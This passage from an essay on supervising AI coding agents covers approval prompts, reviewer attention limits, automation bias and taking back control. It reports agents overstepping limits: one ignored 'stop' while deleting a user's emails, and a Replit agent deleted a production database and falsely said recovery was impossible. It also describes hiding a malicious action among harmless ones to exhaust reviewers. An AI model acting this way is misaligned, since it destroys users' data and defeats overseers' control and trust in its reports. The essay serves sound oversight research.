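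| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. It highlights the two log events that support this, and leaves the person to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

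Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first version to the last, mostly because people were given more facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced them further, but the study was too small to establish this. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People decided about five seconds faster when the consequence was stated than with the log. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of these two versions.

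The fall from 55.0% to 24.2% may exaggerate what a real user would gain. The two simplest prompts left out the user's restriction, which the volunteers hadn't written. A real user who had asked for totals only might remember doing so. But the volunteers also had an advantage, because half of the requests were unsafe and judging them was their only task. A developer who sees one dangerous request in several hundred, while thinking about something else, will probably miss more than a quarter of the dangerous ones.

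Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 40 short prompts take 11 minutes and 40 consequence prompts take 22. Few people would accept the extra time for routine commands, but it would be reasonable for a few serious ones.

The prompt also relies on software to find the consequence. In a separate test without people, the software detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest. When it blocked actions without asking anyone, it cut one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. This weakens the case for asking people about violations the software can already identify. A person is more useful when the evidence is incomplete. The software reports those cases separately, as neither safe nor forbidden.

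### How more prompts can catch less harm

It seems obvious that a system that asks about more actions is safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, disputes this with a model in which every prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, including prompts about harmless actions. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of prompts, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further prompt, until it reaches 20% and stays there:

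reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (prompts so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2

Suppose the capacity is 25 prompts, and an agent takes 200 actions in a day. Ten are dangerous, and they come at regular intervals.

If the system asks about all 200 actions, the ten dangerous ones appear at prompts 20, 40, 60 and so on. The reviewer's chance of catching the dangerous action is 100% at prompt 20, 70% at prompt 40, 30% at prompt 60, and 20% at each of the other seven. On average, the reviewer catches 1 + 0.7 + 0.3 + (7 × 0.2) = 3.4 of the ten.

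Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only the 40 riskiest-looking actions and lets the other 160 run. The filter misses two of the ten dangerous actions, which run unreviewed. The other eight arrive as prompts 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40. The reviewer is certain to catch the first five, and the chances for the last three are 90%, 80% and 70%. On average, the reviewer catches 7.4 dangerous actions, more than twice as many as before, with a fifth of the prompts.

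Even if the filter found only four of the ten dangerous actions, and they arrived as prompts 10, 20, 30 and 40, the reviewer would catch 3.6 on average, slightly more than by checking every action.

Turan's own simulation uses 125 actions labeled by hand and scored for risk by a language model. With a capacity of 25, the best policy asked about 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when asking about everything. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system asked about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it asked about 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

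As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from assuming that attention runs down in this way, so they aren't evidence about real people. The model also assumes that attention doesn't recover after a break. Anthropic's experiment supports the decline but not the starting level. If a reviewer instead caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as the testers did, asking about all 200 actions would catch 0.7 of the ten dangerous ones on average, and asking about the filtered 40 would catch 1.4. Fewer prompts would still be better, but more than eight dangerous actions would get through either way.

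At that level, a defender of automated review would ask why the filter doesn't block all 40 actions it picked out. That would stop eight dangerous actions instead of one or two, but it would also stop 32 harmless ones. The value of a prompt therefore depends on how well the person can tell the dangerous actions from the harmless ones, and a tired or uninformed person can't do that well.

Turan's model also suggests that reducing the number of prompts helps only people who have too many. In Yan's experiment, participants who answered 18 prompts blocked slightly more overreach than those who answered ten. Eighteen is below every capacity in the worked examples, so the model wouldn't predict any benefit from showing fewer.

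### Careful developers and persuaded experts

Careless approval does not seem to be limited to careless people. In the survey of 203 developers mentioned earlier, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

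A developer can look at a code change for as long as they like and return to it later. A command may leave nothing in the code to inspect, so the developer may never use the habits that make someone a good code reviewer.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

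The volunteers described their own habits, and hearing about an incident may not have affected those habits. For example, people who give agents more freedom may run into more problems. Still, the result is a bad sign for measures that rely on awareness, such as the AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias.

Experts do not always judge independently when the agent gives its answer first. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an Anthropic trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis used Claude Code to evaluate a program for farmers. They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, and then recommend whether to expand the program or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes one of these decisions, which was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating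 cost.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

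Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). But even when analysts had taken a position and the agent then disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore make the final decision personally after the agent had largely determined it through the earlier ones.

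The 86% figure doesn't show that people fail to catch harm, because none of the options was harmful. The analysts had two reasonable options and an hour to finish, so taking the agent's suggestion may have been sensible. The study also used a single task with made-up data, an agent instructed to take sides, and analysts who were new to agriculture. But ordinary agents have leanings too. KIberblick notes that without those instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

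The trial is most relevant to plan approval, because the agent writes the plan and the person reads its arguments before forming a view. People often reject plans, which suggests they notice when a plan doesn't match what they asked for. They may be much less likely to notice a choice they never thought about, because nothing in the plan looks wrong.

### When asking works

Asking works best when the answer depends on something the person knows and the agent doesn't, such as whose files they meant or whether they want their travel made public. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. A question about intent is also easier to answer than one about whether a command is safe, which requires technical knowledge and often an investigation.

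The person also needs something concrete to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, less often approved four kinds of risky action without close review. These included destructive commands and access to secrets. This may be because careful people are more likely to read diffs, but the result fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that fuller information was associated with fewer unsafe approvals.

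Knowledge of the subject helps if people use it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals complete a data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and got less done as a result. The specialists in Anthropic's trial were also experts, but their decisions had no wrong answer for them to detect. In such cases, it would probably help if people wrote down their own preference before seeing the agent's.

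All of this takes time, so a system can ask for it only occasionally. A person might reasonably spend half a minute on each of five serious requests a day, but nobody will do so for two hundred. The "ask" setting should therefore be for actions people expect to refuse sometimes. If they already know the answer, "allow" or "never" saves them the prompt, and "never" also protects them when they aren't paying attention.

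Attentive volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. That may be tolerable for reversible actions, but irreversible ones need a firm limit as well as a prompt.

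## Can a person who was not asked step back in time?

If a system prompts the person only before a few serious actions, it does everything else without asking. The person can still step in when something goes wrong, but supporters of supervision by exception have to show that people do so in time to prevent damage. Engineers studied this problem in factories, aircraft and cars long before AI agents existed. They found that people who only watch a machine get worse at taking over from it, which they call the out-of-the-loop problem.

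### What people lose by watching

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered operators who supervise an automated industrial plant and take over when it behaves abnormally. These operators gradually lose three things they need in order to take over.

The first is manual skill. When experienced operators change a setting by hand, the plant moves smoothly to the new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the plant swings above and below the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a year watching may control the plant no better than a beginner. A takeover also usually happens when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

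Operators also forget how the plant behaves, since people remember what they use often and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that practice. Anthropic's engineers and researchers now estimate that they use Claude in 60% of their work, and some similarly fear losing the skills they need to write and criticize code.

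Finally, a supervisor lacks an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time, and decides with very little information.

Watching more closely doesn't help much. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't help either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

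### Why partial automation did better

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris measured the effect in an experiment. Participants chose routes in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, an early kind of AI program that applies rules. Depending on their group, the program only gave advice, acted if they agreed, acted unless they vetoed, or did everything itself. The program then failed, and the researchers timed how long participants took to decide without it. They also tested situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next.

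People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand, and the intermediate arrangements did less harm. Those under full automation still knew the basic facts but understood their meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires a person to work out how the facts fit together, a step they can skip when they watch a program choose.

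A later experiment with 30 people suggests that which part of the work a machine does matters more than how much of it is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared ten ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. When everything worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out decisions they had made themselves. When the automation failed, the same arrangement made recovery harder. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a set of slides for a talk, Endsley adds that people recovered most slowly when they could queue up tasks in advance for the computer to work through.

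People use coding agents in much the same way. The user decides what should happen, often as a list of tasks, and the agent carries it out. If the laboratory results apply, this arrangement, which makes agents productive, also leaves people least prepared to take over.

The comparison has limits, because taking over an agent's work is usually less urgent than taking over an aircraft. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and notes that an aircraft in flight must be stabilized instead. Most coding tasks can stop halfway without harm, although a half-finished change to a live database is more like the aircraft. With most agents, the user has to notice the problem and stop the agent quickly, but can take longer to work out what happened and take over.

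Noticing a problem and stopping the automation may not be enough if people take too long to understand what has happened. Endsley describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked "R", so they entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R was a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew noticed more than a minute later, spent several minutes working out what had happened, and then turned back. The aircraft was descending all this time, and nothing suggests that they knew how close the mountains were. It crashed after they had corrected the turn, killing 159 people.

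### How long drivers need

The most precise measurements come from studies of cars that drive themselves part of the time. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until an alarm signals the driver to take over, and researchers measure how long the driver takes to steer, brake or switch the automation off.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking away from the road. They took less time when the situation was urgent or they had already practiced a takeover. Times also varied more between drivers in conditions with a longer average, so the slowest drivers in those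 conditions took much longer than the average.

Urgency makes these times shorter than they would be in ordinary use, because a driver who is about to hit something grabs the wheel whether or not they are ready. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive in a simulator and asked them to take control when nothing was wrong. Half did so within about four and a half seconds when they had been watching the road, and within about six when they had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. A car that allows six seconds for a handover would give the typical driver enough time, but many others would need longer.

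These times record only when drivers took control, and understanding the traffic takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds to 34 people, who then placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds. Participants' placement of the cars stopped improving at around seven to 12 seconds, but their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver could therefore have both hands on the wheel after three seconds and still not know that the car behind is approaching fast.

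All of these drivers also had an alarm or a clear request to take over. A person supervising an AI agent often has neither, since an action the program classifies as correct would not normally trigger an alarm. A command that deletes a folder can also finish in under a second, less time than the fastest driver in these studies took to touch the wheel. A person who steps in can therefore rarely prevent harm from a single fast action, though they can prevent harm that builds up over many actions.

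### More auto-approval, more interruptions

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers late 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, before auto mode existed. People who had used the program fewer than 50 times ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, a setting in which the program doesn't wait for the user to approve actions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

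Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with about ten sessions behind them. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the next time the agent stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a sign that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience, and that their supervision becomes better targeted. Beginners check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when they see a problem. The company concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to intervene.

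The reasons people interrupted give this reading some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. People who do this are following the work. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The other reading is that users supervise less. Under full auto-approval, a user can no longer refuse each action that would have triggered a prompt and can only interrupt. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run to the end. A rise of four percentage points in interruptions seems small compared with the number of checks they gave up, though most of those checks may have been worthless.

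The data are consistent with either reading. Both rates are averages over all sessions, so the people who interrupt more aren't necessarily the ones who auto-approve more. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the original default pushed beginners toward approving each action. People who disliked the program may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

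The frequency of interruptions is also a poor measure of safety. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents both this fall and the rise in interruptions among customers as good signs. Both can be, since a better agent needs less help and a more skilled user knows when to give it, but it is then hard to say what result would have counted against the optimistic reading. A better measure would be the share of harmful actions that people stop before the damage is done. Researchers could estimate this by planting harmless imitations of such actions in auto-approved sessions, as Anthropic later did with approval prompts.

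How long the agent works also matters. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and anyone can watch for that long. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn and past the half-hour limit that Bainbridge described. A person is most likely to have started doing something else during these long turns.

### When the agent stops itself

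People don't have to notice every problem themselves, because agents also stop to ask questions. Claude Code did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%) and getting approval before acting (11%).

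An agent that asks which folder the user meant gives the user a reason to look and something specific to decide, which is an advantage over the machines Bainbridge wrote about. Anthropic trains Claude to ask in ambiguous situations, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also sorted the reasons for both its own stops and people's interruptions.

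An agent can ask only about what it doubts. The earlier case of the agent that deleted branches on a shared server is typical of the errors that questions miss, because the agent acted on its interpretation of the request without doubting it. A person who relies on being asked then gets no warning, like a driver whose car fails without sounding the alarm.

### More output than anyone can read

To interrupt an agent, a person must also see what it is doing, and Anthropic's own staff now have far too much to look at. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote.

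The figures vary greatly between departments, as Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sets out:

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours. The estimates assume 0.75 words per token, the unit in which language models produce text, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of an agent's output is code or routine notes that a test can check. But 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and checking a contract or program takes much longer than reading it once.

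People read only a selection of agents' requests and output, so something has to choose what they see. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Some of that work is building more automation. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and agents that review each other's output. These tools make the volume manageable, but the supervisor then steps in only if the sorting agent passes the problem on.

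Agents are bad at showing which requests matter. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, traces this to an old finding about teamwork between people and machines. To interrupt someone at the right time, an agent needs some idea of what that person is doing and already knows, and these agents have little idea of either.

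Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Anthropic treats this as a bottleneck, and it does limit output. The waiting is reassuring for human control because it means agents still stop for a person, but it also gives companies a strong reason to shorten the wait, and the easiest way to do that is to let agents continue without an answer.

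### An agent that ignored the word "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, described on X what happened when she tried to stop an agent that was emptying her inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. TechCrunch and other news outlets reported the story from her posts and screenshots.

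Yue had asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent ran out of room for the text it was working with. OpenClaw then replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Yue, compaction dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

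She saw this on her phone and sent several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. She shut the program down there. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did, that it had violated the instruction, and that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails without her approval.

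| Part of re-entry | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notice | Worked, because Yue was looking at her phone |
| Understand | Worked well enough, though the cause became clear only later |
| Stop | Failed from the phone and worked at the computer |
| Undo | Slow, with hundreds of emails to find and sort |
| Change the setting | Weak, because the agent saved the rule as a note to itself |

Yue was unusually well placed to step in. She works on making AI systems follow instructions, she was watching at the time, and the problem was obvious. Her attempts to stop the agent failed because her messages went to the same model that was doing the deleting, and nothing outside the model enforced them. Her original instruction had the same weakness, and so does the agent's new note to itself. An approval prompt like Claude Code's would have stayed in force after the compaction.

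Yue called it a rookie mistake and said that success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. This matches Bainbridge's observation that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The test inbox was also too small to trigger the step that failed, which shows why a good record on a small task is weak evidence about a large one.

### Losses that people found afterwards

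Yue saw the deletions happening, but other people have learned of a loss only once it was complete. Such cases show what prevents people from stopping an agent in time. They can't show how often supervision fails, because successful interventions rarely make the news.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database after its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes without permission. By his account, which Fortune and others reported, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Someone who comes back to an agent's work often has to ask the agent what happened, and if Lemkin had believed the false answer, he could have lost the data permanently.

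In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost about two and a half years of students' work from his free data course site while using Claude Code to move another website onto the same cloud account. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He used Terraform, which creates and removes cloud services according to a file listing what exists. The file was missing from his new computer, so the agent created duplicates of services he already had. While it was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev supplied the old file, which listed the live course site. The agent then proposed to remove everything through Terraform because that would be cleaner than deleting items one by one.

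Grigorev saw the proposal and thought it made sense, so he didn't intervene. The command removed the live database along with its automatic backups, which he discovered when he found the course site down. More prompting might not have helped, since he had followed the agent's reasoning and agreed with it. He didn't know that the file now described a different set of services, and he would have had to stop and check it to find out. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his own account, and restored it about a day later.

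## How to make taking back control cheap

Summer Yue saw her agent's mistake almost at once but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. A better stop button would have saved many of her emails. It wouldn't have saved Alexey Grigorev's database, because he could already have stopped his agent but didn't understand what it was about to delete. A designer therefore has to find out which part of taking back control fails before choosing a remedy.

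### Noticing

The most basic aid is a display that always shows how much the system may do without asking. Claude Code shows its permission mode in the terminal's status bar, and its VS Code and desktop versions have similar indicators. But people also have to know what the name of a mode means, and some of the names in Anthropic's documentation are easy to misread:

- In a settings file, the value `default` means Manual mode, although auto mode is now the default.
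- Clicking "don't ask again" allows a command from then on, but in the mode called `dontAsk` the program refuses almost anything that would have needed a prompt.
- In plan mode, the agent can also run commands that the automated reviewer approves, if auto mode is available.

A plain description such as "runs commands without asking you" would take up more space but leave less to remember.

A mode indicator also can't show that the agent has just done something wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. It assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two people noticed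 the assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

Alerts can reduce how much people need to watch, but if every step triggers one, people soon start ignoring them. Alerts are more useful when tied to consequences, such as "60 emails deleted in the last minute" or "first change outside the project folder". The program around the model has to count these events itself, because agents that damage files usually carry on without detecting the damage.

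The evidence for such alerts is indirect. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 45.8% of respondents wanted to see more clearly what an agent had accessed, and approval prompts that state a consequence seem to help people refuse harmful actions. Neither result shows how people would respond to an alert two hours into a session.

A button for taking over doesn't ensure that people notice when they need to use it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people tried several agents, including one that let them take control of its screen at any time. Six said that even with this option, they were unsure when to check.

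### Understanding

Most agents produce a trace, which records the plan, each action, the reason for it and often a screenshot. Traces are long, and 42.1% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. A summary is quicker to read but can hide the step that went wrong.

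In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides that process.

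For the final study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked it to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. The counts in this table follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

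| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster, but they caught the same number of wrong answers as before and were more confident about the ones they missed. The study had so few participants that the time saved could be due to chance, and the increase in false confidence is barely statistically significant. If the increase is real, it matters for taking back control, because people who feel sure that nothing went wrong have no reason to step in.

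The green check marks may have contributed to the problem. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green check mark.

A summary would be safer if it didn't rely on the agent's own account. In the first study, an agent logged adding three items to a shopping cart but had added only two, and the participant believed the log. The program could have shown the cart instead. For a coding agent, the equivalent is a list of the files that actually changed. Participants also valued seeing what the agent had assumed and what it had failed to find, which is where a person is most likely to know better than the agent.

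### Stopping

Unlike Yue's messages, a stop control in the surrounding program doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, because the program stops carrying out the model's tool calls. Claude Code's deny rules work this way and, according to Anthropic, block an action in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts.

Refusing new actions is only part of stopping, however. A complete stop control has to:

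1. refuse every new tool call
2. end the command that is running, or let it finish if ending it halfway would do more harm
3. stop any other agents that have taken over part of the task
4. cancel work that the agent has queued on other machines

When people stop an automated system, it is easy to forget the actions it has already queued. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of programs running on a cluster of servers. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If it hadn't, someone who stopped only Claude a minute later might still have lost the jobs.

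People also need to be able to take back control wherever they notice a problem. If they can start an agent from a phone, they should be able to stop it from the phone.

People may hesitate to stop an agent if stopping could leave the work half done. A designer can reduce that risk by making the agent work in small batches. For example, an agent that moves files could copy 50, check the copies and delete the originals before starting on the next 50. A pause at any point would then leave at least one good copy of every file.

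Resuming should be easy too. Four of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to go back to the step that went wrong, change it and continue from there. If people can only start over, they have a reason to let a doubtful run continue.

A harmless pause also lets the person stop the agent first and work out what happened afterwards. Many people would probably use one, since 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents already interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work.

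### Changing the setting

Stopping an agent doesn't prevent it from doing the same thing again. The best time to offer a change of setting is when the person encounters the problem, so Netflix's autoplay switch is badly placed for people who watch on a television. A coding agent could show, next to each command that ran without a prompt, the rule that allowed it and a button to remove that rule. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees wanted a permanent place to see which permissions are active, which would help people find rules that haven't caused trouble yet.

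It is worth letting people make the change with a single action, because they may keep putting it off if it has become easier but still takes some effort, as in the earlier example of delay.

A change to permissions should also take effect immediately. Michael and Roesner found a clear way to change or revoke permissions in six proposed permission systems, but two of those allow it only between sessions, so a user whose agent goes wrong during a long session can't restrict it until the session ends. In Claude Code, the lasting change is harder to make. One keypress changes the mode for the current session, but changing it for later sessions means editing a settings file.

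### When manual mode checks less

Leaving auto mode with that keypress immediately restores the broad saved rules that the mode suspends, such as one allowing every Python command. The user may not expect this.

Suppose a user saved such a rule last spring and has worked in auto mode since August. When the agent starts running strange Python scripts, the user presses Shift+Tab to return to Manual, expecting to approve each command. The status bar now shows Manual, but the old rule is back in force and the next Python script runs without a prompt. In auto mode, a second model would have reviewed that script, so the user's attempt to take back control removed the only check on it.

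Either about a quarter or nearly half of active terminal users have such a rule, depending on how one reads Anthropic's figures, so this could affect many people.

The automatic return to manual approval after three blocks in a row raises a similar worry. If the old rules also come back then, the checks would weaken just after the reviewer had blocked several actions. Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether the old rules come back.

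Users can avoid this problem by deleting broad rules from the `/permissions` list. Deleting them doesn't affect auto mode, where they are already suspended. Marking a tool "ask" also works, because it overrides any rule that allows the tool, but the prompts then appear in auto mode too. Anthropic could fix the problem for everyone by showing which saved rules are about to apply when a user leaves auto mode and offering to keep them suspended.

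### When to hand control back

A system can hand control back at chosen moments instead of waiting for the person to step in. Zhou and colleagues found that people who checked an agent's work only at the end mostly followed the same routine. They looked at the result, searched from the beginning for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it repeated everything from there.

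The number of steps this routine takes depends on where the mistake is. If step 2 of a ten-step task goes wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent takes ten steps and then repeats nine, making 19. If the person also checks after step 5, the agent takes five steps, repeats four and then takes the last five, making 14. But if the mistake is in step 9, the agent takes 12 steps either way, so the extra check only uses up time.

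Zhou and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model. It uses the chance of an error at each step and the time needed for checking, searching and repeating to choose the checkpoints with the shortest expected total time. In a test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The checkpoints reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

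Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the saving applies to tasks that go wrong. The simulated agent's success rate was only 87.5% to 93% per step, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checkpoints. The model also covers only time, but an agent that is about to make a payment should probably stop however reliable it has been. Zhou and colleagues propose studying compulsory checkpoints for such actions in future work.

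People also differ in how often they want an agent to check with them. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that learns each developer's preference. After every approval or refusal, a small statistical model adjusts how it scores similar actions. In their demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran with a note for later review. The agent asked the developer only about actions that scored below 0.20.

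Two features of Hedwig make it easier to take back control. The program enforces absolute limits, such as never writing to a production folder, and learning can't change them. A developer can also withdraw trust from a whole topic with one command, without erasing everything else the system has learned. By contrast, Michael and Roesner found two proposals that adjust permissions based on users' choices but don't let users prevent or reverse the adjustment.

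There is little evidence yet that Hedwig works. No developers took part in the test. Shukla and colleagues trained it on decisions invented for a cautious and a permissive developer, then ran two small coding tasks once for each developer, with 11 file changes in total. Another model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of these changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the same preferences in an instruction file, asked about two, not counting its standard permission prompts. With the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

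Learning from approvals also has the weakness that Salerno and colleagues warn about, since an approval given out of fatigue counts as much as a considered one. It is also hard to check what such a system has learned. By the paper's own explanation of the numbers, training on the cautious developer made risky kinds of change count more toward automatic approval, when one would expect them to count less. A more careful design would tighten control immediately after a refusal, but ask for an explicit yes before loosening it after a run of approvals.

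### Editing an action

Most approval prompts offer little beyond yes and no. In the first Magentic-UI study, four of the 12 participants wanted to give the agent an alternative instead.

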